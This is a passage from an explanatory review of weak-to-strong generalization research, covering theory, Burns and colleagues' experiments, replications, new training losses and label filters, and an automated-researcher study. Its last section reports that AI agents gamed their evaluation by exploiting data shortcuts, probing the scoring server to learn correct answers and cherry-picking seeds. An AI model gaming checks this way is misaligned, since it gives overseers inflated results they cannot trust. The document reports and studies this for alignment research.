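Charikar and colleagues relaxed the last two assumptions, which added some error terms to the result, and then tested it. In simulations, and when they trained models to predict molecular properties such as solubility, the gain was almost equal to the disagreement. But a large disagreement can also mean a large loss. When they swapped the two models, so that the one with the better representation did the supervising, the student got worse by about the amount of the disagreement. The same happened without a swap when they gave both models too little pretraining data, because the larger network then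 ended up with the poorer representation.

They also suggest selecting among several students by subtracting each student's disagreement with its supervisor from the supervisor's error and taking the student with the lowest result. This picked the best student on two of three molecule datasets. On one of these, though, several results were negative. A valid upper limit on an error can't be negative, so the extra error terms were not negligible. The method also requires knowing the supervisor's error.

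*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification by proving a version for cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. This version also needs a convex set of functions. If the set isn't convex, the student can combine several strong models, which adds an error term that shrinks as the number of models grows.

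Yao and colleagues, whose limit on calibration came up earlier, also have a limit on accuracy that does without convexity. With $d$ as in that limit (the KL divergence between the two models' predictions),

$$|\text{student's error} - \text{supervisor's error}| \le C\sqrt{d}$$

for some constant $C$, with both errors measured by KL divergence as well. This guarantees no improvement, since the student could be worse than its supervisor by the same amount. But it does imply that a student can be much better than its supervisor only if the two disagree a lot, while ordinary training on weak labels tries to make them agree. When Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on a smaller model's labels for too long, it became less accurate than the smaller model.

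A student can be poorly calibrated even in the random case at the start of this section. If it were trained to predict the reviewer's marks, it would be 70% confident in each of its answers, even though all of them are right.

### Weak labels that point to an ability

The results so far give little evidence about where the student's better answers come from. In elicitation, these answers are supposed to come from pretraining, so the labels only have to identify which property the company means. If a random 30% of 100 marks are wrong, correctness will still match about 70 of them, while an unrelated property such as length will match about 50. This gap is nearly always enough to tell the two properties apart, but it would not rule out a human simulator if the reviewer's errors were systematic.

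Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study how training could bring out a partly learned feature in a small network with two layers. They describe each input as a list of $d$ numbers, $x$, and assume that its true reward is a sum with one part for each task:

$$r^*(x) = \sum_k r_k(\theta_k \cdot x).$$

Each part depends on the input only through a single direction, $\theta_k$. Pretraining has narrowed each direction down to a space with $s$ dimensions instead of $d$, but has not identified the direction itself. The weak supervisor is a small network that has learned the direction for one task almost exactly. The strong model generates inputs, nearly all from that task, and learns from the supervisor's scores for them.

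The strong model provably finds the direction from a number of examples that grows roughly as $s^{3/2}$ and does not depend on $d$, apart from logarithmic factors. The more pretraining has narrowed down the possibilities, the fewer labels the strong model needs. In a simulation with $d = 1024$ and $s = 128$, the neurons for the supervisor's task that started close enough to its direction reached an alignment of about 0.95 within 10,000 steps, where 1 is perfect. The neurons for a second task kept their own direction.

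The same network, trained for comparison on true labels with a little random noise, had still not learned the task after 20 million steps, and its neurons for the second task had largely turned towards the first. Much of the difference is probably because this network had to learn from inputs scattered over all 1,024 dimensions, while the other one generated inputs that were nearly all relevant. The result therefore doesn't mean that weak labels are better than true ones.

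Awano and Suzuki say that the strong model surpasses its supervisor, by which they mean that it learns the supervisor's task and keeps its other abilities. They do not show that it makes fewer errors on that task than the supervisor. The supervisor's error limits how precisely the strong model can find the direction, and the theory requires that error to be small. The result therefore supports the idea that weak labels can point to something the model partly knows, but it does not cover a supervisor that is wrong 30% of the time. The analysis also leaves out the training of the network's second layer. The scores provide no signal for the other tasks there, so this training could cause the network to lose its ability to do them.

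### Conditions that nobody can check without the answers

These results all depend on facts about the supervisor's errors. To estimate $c$ for the film reviews, Lang and colleagues had to know which labels were wrong. A company could easily measure how often a student disagrees with the reviewer, but this wouldn't determine the student's accuracy. If the reviewer is right about 70% of programs and the student disagrees with her about 10% of them, the student's accuracy could be anything from 60% to 80%.

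The company could try to find out how random her errors are by having her mark every program twice, with enough time in between for her to forget her first marks. If her errors are the mixture from the start of this section, she will give the same mark twice to the 20% of programs she always gets wrong. On each of the rest, she will repeat her mark with probability 0.875² + 0.125² ≈ 0.78. Overall, her two sets of marks will agree on 82.5% of programs.

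A reviewer who is right about 90.3% of programs and makes only random errors would also give the same mark in both rounds 82.5% of the time, because 0.903² + 0.097² ≈ 0.825. With unlimited data, a student trained on her marks would be right about every program, while one trained on the first reviewer's marks would be right about 80%. The company cannot tell from the second round of marks which reviewer it has. Marks from a different person would help only if that person did not share the first reviewer's systematic errors, and the company would need correct answers to be sure of that.

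## How much does a strong model gain from a weak model's labels?

A student model with enough labels could correct all of its supervisor's random errors, but none of the systematic errors that it could easily learn. Real supervisors presumably make both kinds. In 2023 Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured how much large language models gained when smaller models labelled their training data. Most later work on weak labels follows their design.

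Their models all belonged to the GPT-4 family. They had the same general architecture and pretraining data, but pretraining the largest, GPT-4 itself, had taken roughly ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. All were base models, meaning that OpenAI had pretrained them but not yet turned them into assistants. There were three kinds of task:

- The language tasks came from 22 datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. The researchers turned them all into yes-or-no questions, for example whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct, and balanced them so that guessing would be right half of the time.
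- In the chess puzzles, the model had to write the best next move.
- In reward modelling, the model saw a conversation with two possible replies and predicted which one people had preferred. The data came from the training of ChatGPT's reward models, so the "ground truth" here was itself a set of human judgements.

On the language and reward-modelling tasks, the weak labels were probabilities, such as a 70% chance that an answer is correct. On chess, each label was the single move to which the supervisor gave the highest probability. The table shows the performance gap recovered (PGR) by plain fine-tuning, in which the student learns to predict the weak labels.

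| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | With a larger student and the same supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 for some narrow gaps | PGR falls |
| Reward modelling | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Little improvement |

Students were more accurate than their supervisors in nearly every combination of model sizes. But the result was discouraging for reward modelling, which RLHF depends on. Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

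"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" leaves open why the language tasks went so much better. One likely reason is that the ability was easy to draw out. When given a short prompt with five correctly answered examples, the largest models did about as well on many of these tasks as after fine-tuning on ground truth. Predicting which reply ChatGPT's raters preferred may depend more on the raters' particular tastes, which a model would partly have to learn from the labels.

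### Which mistakes the students copied

Suppose a supervisor is 70% accurate and its student gives the same answer on 85% of test questions. The supervisor is right on only 70% of the questions, so the student must have copied its mistakes on at least another 15%, which is half of the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning produced high agreement in all three kinds of task, often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy.

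Larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to fit them. This is somewhat reassuring, but it may be true only because small models' errors are hard for large models to predict.

The researchers tested the opposite extreme by adding the supervisor's verdict to every question, worded as the opinion of the person asking. The student could then match its training labels by repeating the verdict. With plain fine-tuning, the average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. Real training data would not normally contain the labeller's opinion, but a model that could predict that opinion very accurately could match the labels in much the same way.

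In another experiment, the researchers controlled the type of error in the labels. They trained simple classifiers on one model's internal representation of a set of science questions. The weak supervisors could use only some of the features, while the students could use all of them, so a student could imitate its supervisor exactly. These students hardly improved on their supervisors. When the researchers instead made equally inaccurate labels by flipping correct ones at random, the students became much more accurate than their labels. When they added random errors to one weak supervisor's labels, the students recovered roughly that supervisor's original accuracy, removing the random errors but keeping the systematic ones.

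In reward modelling, when the gap between supervisor and student was wide, the fall in accuracy mentioned earlier began well before the student had seen every label once. The student couldn't have memorised labels through repetition, so it was presumably learning a pattern in the supervisor's errors. When the researchers made labels that were wrong on the longest questions, an easy pattern to learn, this happened much faster.

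Stopping early is the obvious remedy, but the weak labels are a poor guide to when to stop. On the language tasks, the researchers stopped training when the student agreed best with held-out weak labels. Stopping when it was most accurate on the ground truth would have given a PGR about 0.1 higher. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) finds the same pattern in theory. It proves that, for a small two-layer image network with plenty of data, the gain over the supervisor arises early in training. The student got worse when training went on too long.

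A student may learn more from weak labels than is evident from its answers. When Burns and colleagues fine-tuned the large model on weak labels and then trained a probe on its activations with ground truth, the probe's accuracy rose from the 72% mentioned earlier to 78%. Fine-tuning on flawed labels had made the truth easier to extract from the activations. This is not a solution in itself, because the probe still needed correct labels, but it suggests that some of the problem lies in how the student turns what it represents into answers.

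### Letting the student disagree

Plain fine-tuning penalises the strong model whenever it disagrees with the weak model's labels, even when it is right. The auxiliary confidence loss, Burns and colleagues' most successful remedy on the language tasks, reduces this penalty by treating the strong model's own answer as a second label.

Let $p$ be the student's probability that the answer to a question is yes, and $w$ the probability in the weak label. Let $h$ be the student's answer rounded to 1 (yes) if $p$ is above a threshold $t$, and otherwise to 0 (no). The loss is

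$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(p, w) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(p, h),$$

where CE is cross-entropy and $\alpha$ is the weight on the student's own answer. Training on this loss has the same effect as training the student towards a single target,

$$(1-\alpha)\,w + \alpha h.$$

Suppose the question is whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct. The student says yes with a probability of 0.8, but the weak label is 0.3. Plain fine-tuning would push the student from 0.8 towards 0.3, which would turn its yes into a no. With $t = 0.5$ the student's rounded answer is 1, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ the target is

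$$0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.65.$$

Training still makes the student less confident, but it keeps answering yes. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.75 for the largest students. With that value, the target would be 0.825, and training would make the student slightly more confident that the weak model's label is wrong.

The student needs to learn what the task is before its predictions can sensibly override the labels, so $\alpha$ starts at 0 and rises to its full value over the first 20% of training. When $\alpha$ reaches 0.25, the target in the example is 0.475, still on the label's side of 0.5. After the rise, labels are much less able to change the student's predictions. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and a threshold of 0.5, the target is at least 0.5 whenever the student predicts yes, however low the weak label is. A lot therefore depends on what the student learns in the first 20% of training.

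The formula works the same way whether or not the student is right. If the proposed answer in the example were wrong, the label of 0.3 would be more accurate than the student's prediction, and the loss would help preserve the student's mistake. We should expect the loss to help when the student is usually right where it disagrees with its supervisor, which is more likely if the student is much more capable.

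The researchers also adjusted the threshold so that exactly half of the student's answers in each batch of training examples counted as yes. If the student gave a probability above 0.5 to 24 questions out of 32, the threshold would rise until only 16 counted. This presumably stops the student from reinforcing a drift towards saying yes to everything. Adjusting the threshold made little difference in most cases but a large difference in a few. It also requires knowing what share of the answers should be yes, which the software company from earlier would have to estimate from the reviewer's flawed marks.

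For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, and in a few cases they agreed with the ground truth more often than with the supervisor. They also overfitted less. When the gap between supervisor and student was wide, stopping training at the best point, rather than the point chosen using the weak labels, raised PGR by about 0.15 with plain fine-tuning but only about 0.05 with the confidence loss.

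The loss did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for smaller students, and it reduced accuracy on some datasets. Students that saw the supervisor's label in every question still had an average PGR of only 0.046 with the loss, although their PGR improved on several tasks.

### Smaller steps and extra text

On chess, plain fine-tuning recovered much more when supervisor and student were close in size, so Burns and colleagues tried to cross a large gap in size in several small steps. The smallest model labelled puzzles for a somewhat larger one, which labelled new puzzles for the next. They used two intermediate models before the final student, and a fresh set of 50,000 puzzles for each step.

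This method, called bootstrapping, improved the PGR on chess, especially for larger students. With plain fine-tuning, accuracy almost stopped improving beyond a certain student size, but with bootstrapping it kept rising. Early experiments found only small improvements on the language tasks and none in reward modelling. That makes sense, because a narrower gap between teacher and student didn't give a higher PGR on those tasks.

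For reward modelling, the researchers tried to make the task more salient to the student before it saw any labels, which is why they gave it the extra training on the text of conversations. They reasoned from the fact that a model trained to predict the text of online reviews comes to represent whether a review is positive, even if nobody tells it to. The extra training, which even included the replies that raters had ranked worst, raised the PGR by roughly 0.1 to 0.2. When the researchers also used ground truth to choose when to stop training, the PGR reached 0.3 to 0.4, about as good as on the other tasks. But people or stronger models had written some of the replies, so the text may have contained information that no weak supervisor could have given.

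Many other methods brought no real improvement, though Burns and colleagues did not tune them carefully. These included several standard ways of restraining a model during training, a loss designed for noisy labels, and averaging the model's parameters over training. Keeping only the 5% to 20% of labels the supervisor was most confident about helped when the labels were around 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate. The researchers present even their successful methods as proofs of concept, since none worked on every task.

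### The same experiment on open models

EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B, a model 16 times the size, as the student. The student did better than the supervisor on all 21 datasets where there was a gap to recover, so the basic effect doesn't depend on OpenAI's private models.

The evidence for the confidence loss was weaker. The confidence loss did better than ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets. If it made no difference and the datasets were independent, it would do better on 16 or more only about 1.3% of the time. But EleutherAI used two tests that also account for the size of the differences, and these gave probabilities of 13.5% and 7.9%. The differences on the five datasets where it did worse must have been fairly large compared with those on the other 16.

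This does not really contradict Burns and colleagues. EleutherAI estimated where its two models would fall on their graph, and the confidence loss had made little difference at that point either. The replication could not test the loss at the much wider gaps between weak and strong models where it had mattered most.

EleutherAI also tried several changes of its own:

- It had the trained student relabel its own training data, trained a fresh copy on the new labels, and then did this again. Performance did not consistently improve.
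- It replaced the student's rounded answers in the confidence loss with its actual probabilities. In a separate test, it trained only on questions where the student was unsure. Neither was convincingly better than cross-entropy.
- It trained simple classifiers on the original large model's activations, using the weak labels. It used them to answer the test questions directly, to relabel the training data, or to remove the 10% of labels with which they disagreed most. These versions occasionally beat plain fine-tuning on a dataset, but overall they did worse.

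EleutherAI suggests that plain fine-tuning may already elicit nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. This could be right for models of this size. But these changes may also have helped so little because they all used only the weak labels and what the student already represented, which added no information about when the student was right to disagree with the labels.

A strong model does not always become more accurate than its weak supervisor. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), a 224-million-parameter model learned to classify text for filtering pretraining data, using labels from a 13-million-parameter model. The larger model became more accurate than the smaller one at classifying individual tokens, but was consistently less accurate at classifying whole documents.

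### New losses, and asking what the student knows

Researchers have since proposed many alternatives to the confidence loss. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) compared several of them, with Qwen-14B as the student and either GPT-2 or Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor. The table gives PGRs on three of the original language datasets: SciQ (science questions), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and CosmosQA (common sense in reading).

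| Training method | SciQ, GPT-2 labels | BoolQ, GPT-2 labels | CosmosQA, GPT-2 labels | SciQ, Qwen labels | BoolQ, Qwen labels | CosmosQA, Qwen labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Confidence loss | 0.61 | −0.11 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Product loss | 0.59 | −0.16 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Adaptive loss | 0.32 | −0.08 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
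| Reverse KL | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Selective method | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

The product loss multiplies the student's and the supervisor's probabilities to get the target, and the adaptive loss varies the weight on the student's own answer. The next two losses keep the weak label as the only target but measure the student's disagreement with it differently. The Jensen–Shannon loss, for instance, limits how much any one label can add to the student's loss, so a confident mistake by the supervisor should do less damage. It is one of a group of losses that Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025) proposed for weak labels in *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence*.

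None of these losses was best in every case. On BoolQ with GPT-2's labels, the confidence loss produced a student with 62.2% accuracy, below GPT-2's own 64.9%. The earlier results suggested the loss would help more here, because the gap between labeller and student was wider than with Qwen-1.8B's labels. GPT-2's labels may have been so poor that the student's early answers were often wrong, and the loss then reinforced those errors. With Qwen-1.8B's better labels, the same loss nearly doubled the PGR on BoolQ.

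The last row is the researchers' own method, which uses weak labels only where the student probably does not know the answer:

1. They have the strong model answer questions from another dataset, the ARC science exams, and use the ground truth to mark which answers are right.
2. They train the model to predict, from a question alone, whether it would answer correctly.
3. On the new task, they train the student on its own answer wherever this predicted chance is above 80%, and on the weak label elsewhere.
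4. They adjust each of these remaining weak labels slightly towards the labels of questions that the model represents as similar.

This method gave the highest PGR in all six columns, although on BoolQ with Qwen's labels it beat the next best method by only 0.06 points of accuracy. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the other methods had no correct labels from ARC. Training the student on the ARC prediction task and on unchanged weak labels at the same time gave a PGR of 0.64 on SciQ, compared with 0.45 for plain fine-tuning and 0.71 for the full method. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra training rather than from choosing between labels.

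The predictions also have to remain accurate on new tasks. The researchers measured this by how often the model gave a higher score to a question it could answer than to one it could not, where 50% is chance. After training on ARC, the figure was 89% on SciQ, 64% on Winogrande, a harder test of common sense, and 48% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The predictions were no better than chance on the mathematics problems, though the researchers describe the generalisation as decent. A superhuman model would be doing tasks further from its labelled data than these are from ARC.

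### Filtering the labels

*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) also uses correct labels from another dataset, but uses them to train a small classifier that predicts, from the supervisor's activations at the end of its answer, whether the answer is correct. The classifier then scores the supervisor's labels on a new dataset, and the student trains only on those with the highest scores.

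For general knowledge, they trained the classifier on MMLU's exam questions and tested students on five other multiple-choice question sets. The table shows the average results for OLMo2-13B with labels from OLMo2-1B, which was 43.1% accurate. They report the share of the improvement from ground-truth training that each method recovered, measured from the student's accuracy before training. The PGRs are calculated from their accuracies.

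| Student's training | Accuracy | PGR | Share of the improvement recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 0.81 | 0 |
| Weak labels chosen at random | 74.7% | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| Labels the supervisor was most confident in | 75.1% | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| Labels the classifier trusted most | 80.9% | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Ground truth | 81.2% | 1 | 1 |

Training on randomly chosen labels gave the student a PGR of 0.83, only slightly above the 0.81 it would have had with no training. Measured from that starting point, the student gained very little from these unfiltered labels, but nearly as much from filtered labels as from ground truth. Across eight pairs of models, students trained on filtered labels were statistically indistinguishable from those trained on ground truth in five cases, better in one and worse in two.

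The results were less clear in mathematics. A 1.7-billion-parameter supervisor that solved only 4.3% of problems from AIME, a difficult competition, supplied the labels for an 8-billion-parameter student. Reinforcement learning with the filtered labels raised the student's score from 18.9% to 26.6%, compared with 27.4% using ground truth. But labels chosen without the filter raised it to 26.0%, so the filter added only 0.6 points.

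On chess puzzles, Qwen3-14B reached 44.1% when trained on filtered labels from Qwen3-0.6B, compared with 39.9% when trained on the same number of correct labels, the usual ceiling. The filter also determined which puzzles the student saw, and it tended to choose easier ones. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues gave the student correct labels for those same puzzles, it reached 43.6%, so most of the advantage came from the choice of puzzles. Ease was not the whole explanation, since randomly chosen puzzles with the same mix of difficulty gave only 35.9% with unfiltered labels. In the OLMo2 family, the 13-billion-parameter student reached 41.5% with filtered labels and 54.5% with ground truth, so the filter left a large gap there.

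They also combined filtering with bootstrapping, training a chain of students from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, each on the filtered labels of the one before. The final student reached 48.2%. Without filtering, the same chain reached only 39.1%, barely better than the 38.1% from training the largest model directly on the smallest one's labels. In this experiment, bootstrapping helped much more when the worst labels were removed at each step.

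Filtering worked far better here than it had for Burns and colleagues or EleutherAI, probably because the classifier had learned from correct labels to recognise the supervisor's mistakes. Those labels must come from a similar task, and the classifier became less reliable when the form of the task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. The classifier also needs the supervisor's activations. The software company could not get these from its reviewer, so it would have to predict her mistakes from the programs or from how she behaves while marking them.

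### Supervisors on unfamiliar ground

In most of these experiments, the supervisor labels the same kind of data that it trained on. But people supervising a very capable model might often have to judge unfamiliar material, as the company's reviewer would if they had only worked on websites and now had to mark software for medical devices.

Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained a weak image classifier on ordinary photographs and had it label photographs that each had one of 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur or noise. They then trained a strong model on these labels. For 11 of the 19 kinds, the strong model was less accurate than the weak one.

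They next used three collections in which the change was more natural: animals photographed by different cameras, tissue samples from different hospitals, and satellite images from different periods. The supervisor was AlexNet, and the student was a modern image model with a new final layer. The average PGR was only 0.02 with plain training, 0.03 with the confidence loss, and 0.07 with bootstrapping. With plain training, the same kinds of model had a PGR of about 0.6 when both supervisor and student worked with ordinary photographs.

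Their own method, RAVEN, uses several weak models and learns how much weight to give each one. The strong model first trains only on images that all the weak models label the same way. It then trains on all the images, gradually giving more weight to the weak models whose labels best match its current answers. Without the first stage, the strong model might favour whichever weak model happened to share its initial guesses.

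By the end of training, the student usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, although it never saw the ground truth. With three supervisors, the average PGR was 0.16, compared with 0.10 for weighting them equally. This is a 55% improvement, as Jeon and colleagues say, but the student still fell far short of its ceiling. On the animal photographs, it was 52.8% accurate, whereas training on ground truth gave 94.8%.

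RAVEN did better on text. It raised the PGR from 0.30 to 0.86 when Qwen2.5-0.5B models labelled Amazon reviews by unfamiliar customers for Qwen2.5-7B. But the gap was only 4.4 points of accuracy, so the improvement was about 2.5 points.

In the main experiments, the weak models differed only in the random seeds used to train them. RAVEN also beat the alternatives when the weak models had different designs or training data. A company could try something similar with several code reviewers, giving more weight to those whose marks best fit what the strong model already represents. But if all the reviewers miss the same kind of bug, the programs they agree on, which the strong model learns from first, will include their shared mistakes.

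## What did automated researchers find when they searched for better methods?

People devised all the losses and filters in the last section, and none worked equally well in every setting. In April 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study in which AI agents searched for better methods. These agents are models that write and run their own code and decide what to try next. Wen and colleagues report that nine agents reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.97 on a task where two of the human researchers had reached 0.23.

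The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which is about eight times as large. Both are small enough that a fine-tuning run took less than two hours. The three tasks were deciding which of two chat replies is better, checking solutions to math problems, and checking programs. Each task had one test set that resembled the training data and another that was different or harder. For math, the harder set came from the AIME competition.

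The two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods. These were plain training on the weak labels, training only on the labels the supervisor was confident about, having the strong model label the data itself, and training the strong model to write critiques that help the supervisor judge. Their best result on the chat task was 0.23.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the chat task for five days (800 agent-hours), at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent had its own workspace, the researchers' code for the earlier methods, and a forum where the agents shared their findings. The correct labels stayed on a separate server, which returned a PGR whenever an agent submitted predictions.

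The researchers also gave each agent a different research direction, which they kept short and vague. One direction, quoted in the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (*Import AI 454*, 2026), was to combine weak-to-strong supervision with unsupervised elicitation. Agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few ideas, such as training the student on its own labels. They still reached almost three times the human score, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). In smaller development runs, agents were less successful when given a fixed workflow or a list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance.

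Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93. Three of them mainly change how much the student relies on each weak label:

- Overlap Density (0.75) keeps the half of the labels that best fit the strong model's own representation of the data. It favours labels that similar examples share, which fits the theory of Lang and colleagues.
- MDL Curriculum (0.68) trains the student for two passes on the half of the examples where the supervisor is most confident. It then trains for three passes on all the examples, at half the learning rate.
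- Epiplexity (0.62) has the strong model relabel each half of the data after training on the other half. It then measures how much the loss on each example falls during training, and moves the labels that the model hardly learns towards 50%.

MDL Curriculum differs only slightly from one of the researchers' own baselines, training on confident labels, but its PGR is about three times the researchers' 0.23. Either two people with a free choice of methods could have done much better than 0.23, or the agents' repeated use of the scoring server inflated their results. The agents also had far more time, 800 hours compared with a total of 112 for the researchers if each worked eight hours a day.

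### A truth probe and a check on order

A model that judges which of two replies is better should prefer the same reply when they change places. The method that scored 0.93 uses this fact throughout:

1. Show the strong model each training pair in both orders, and record its activations at every layer.
2. At each layer, train a probe by contrast-consistent search, which uses no labels and looks for a direction in the activations that gives the two orders opposite, confident answers. Keep the probe with the lowest loss.
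3. The probe does not reveal which end of its direction means "better". Choose the end that agrees with the weak labels on most pairs.
4. Give each pair a weight. If the probe and the weak label agree, the weight is the higher of their two confidences. If they disagree, at least one must be wrong, so the weight is the lower confidence multiplied by a small constant.
5. Draw a new training set in which pairs with a high weight appear more often. Include both orders of each pair, and fine-tune the student on the supervisor's probabilities for one pass.
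6. Improve the student further without labels, using the evolution strategy explained below.
7. Repeat all of this with 16 random seeds. For each seed, average the student's answers over the two orders. Then convert the 16 results to log-odds, drop the highest and lowest 15%, and average the rest.

The evolution strategy in step 6 works by trial and error. Let $\theta$ be the student's LoRA parameters, a small set of extra parameters that are cheap to train. The program draws a random change $\delta$ of typical size $\sigma$ and tests the student with $\delta$ added and with $\delta$ subtracted. If the scores are $f_+$ and $f_-$, it updates the parameters to

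$$\theta + \alpha\,\frac{f_+ - f_-}{2\sigma}\,\delta,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The parameters therefore move towards whichever version scored higher.

The score is an average over 200 random training pairs. Let $p$ be the student's probability that the first reply is better, and $q$ its probability that the first reply is better after they change places. A consistent student has $q = 1 - p$. The score for one pair is

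$$\bigl(1 - |p - (1-q)|\bigr) \times |2p - 1|,$$

which is high only if the student is both consistent and confident. With $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.2$, it is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A student that simply favours whichever reply comes first might have $p = q = 0.9$, which scores 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A student that always answers 0.5 is perfectly consistent but scores 0.

Like other consistency checks, this score would not change if all the student's verdicts were reversed. The weak labels have to prevent such a reversal, through the choice in step 3 and the training in step 5. Much of the rest of the result comes from the strong model's own consistency. Wen and colleagues deliberately allowed methods that do not depend on generalizing from weak labels, so a PGR of 0.93 here is not directly comparable with the results of Burns and colleagues, whose students learned mostly from the labels.

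### Treating the weak label as a noisy signal

The method that scored 0.78 estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, and combines this with the strong model's own opinion by Bayes' rule. Suppose the strong model gives a probability $\pi$ that a statement is true, the weak supervisor labels it false, and the supervisor is wrong at a rate $e$ on true and false statements alike. Then the probability that the statement is true is

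$$\frac{\pi e}{\pi e + (1-\pi)(1-e)}.$$

If $\pi$ is 0.8 and the supervisor is wrong 30% of the time, this is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.24}{0.38} \approx 0.63.$$

The result still favours the strong model's answer, though with less confidence than before. If the supervisor is wrong only 10% of the time, the result is 0.08/0.26 ≈ 0.31, which favours the weak label. In general, the result favours the strong model's answer over the label when $\pi$ is greater than $1 - e$, meaning the strong model's confidence is higher than the supervisor's accuracy.

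The full method lets the error rate vary between examples. On the chat task, "true" means the first reply is better.

1. Before any training, get the strong model's preference between the two replies, using several wordings of the question and both orders. Three wordings give six preferences, each expressed as log-odds. Their average supplies $\pi$.
2. Record four features of each pair: the weak label's confidence, the strong model's average preference, how much its six preferences vary, and whether the average agrees with the weak label.
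3. Fit two logistic functions of these features. One, $r_1$, gives the probability that the supervisor says "true" when the answer is true, and the other, $r_0$, the probability that it says "true" when the answer is false. Choose the parameters that make the actual weak labels most probable, given that the supervisor should say "true" with probability $\pi r_1 + (1-\pi) r_0$.
4. Apply Bayes' rule with these rates to get a corrected probability for each pair. Sharpen the probabilities that are already confident, and soften the uncertain ones.
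5. Fine-tune the strong model on the corrected probabilities. Then use its new predictions to refit the two functions and correct the labels again. Do this step twice.

The finished student answers test questions by itself, with no correction.

Step 3 uses no correct answers, so it can only estimate the supervisor's error rate by comparing the weak labels with the strong model's predictions. If the strong model is confidently wrong about a whole class of examples, the fit will tend to count the disagreements as supervisor errors, and the correction will preserve the strong model's mistake. The method is also not strictly Bayesian, because one of the features it uses to predict the weak label is whether that label agrees with the strong model.

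### Other tasks and a production model

To test whether the agents' ideas worked on other tasks, the researchers applied two methods from the chat task to mathematics and code. They could retune the settings but not change the methods. Anthropic reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code.

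These scores are better evidence than the 0.97 because the agents weren't trying to raise them when they developed the methods. Wen and colleagues think the second method failed on code because it relied heavily on the answers the strong model gave before training, which were much less accurate on code than on mathematics.

The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using chat helpfulness data and Anthropic's production training infrastructure. Their best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues identify the method as the Bayesian one, which had scored 0.78, although Anthropic's summary and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* both describe it as the agents' most effective. The trial is therefore probably weak evidence of whether the methods that scored above 0.9 would have worked.

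Their explanation is that the base model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. This fits the formula. If the strong model gives "true" a probability of only 0.55 and a supervisor with a 30% error rate answers "false", the corrected probability of "true" is 0.34, so the student still learns the supervisor's answer. The researchers had made the model choose between A and B in a single token. They suspect that letting it reason first would have drawn out stronger preferences, but had not tried it.

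### Higher scores without a better method

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without learning from a weak supervisor. On mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it could ignore the supervisor. On code, agents worked out which programs came from the same language model and which of these groups contained more correct programs. The researchers had used programs from many models to avoid this kind of clue. Agents also wrote and ran tests for the programs, which would be sensible for the software company to do but isn't a way of learning from weak labels.

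The patterns behind the shortcuts in the data also held in the harder test sets, so those sets did not expose the shortcuts. The researchers therefore reserved mathematics and code for the transfer tests and had the agents develop their methods on the chat task, which was harder to exploit.

Agents also exploited the scoring server by changing their answer to one test question, resubmitting, and learning the correct answer from whether the PGR rose or fell. They did this for the five questions they were least sure about. On a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions with a 20-point gap between supervisor and ceiling, correcting five answers would add at most 0.025 to the PGR, though an agent could repeat the process. In the most extreme case of picking lucky random seeds, an agent used the best-scoring model to train the next generation of models, then picked the best of those.

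Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, about 10 over hundreds of hours. With looser limits, the agents planned their submissions more carefully and still used the same tricks. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they fixed one weakness, the agents found others.

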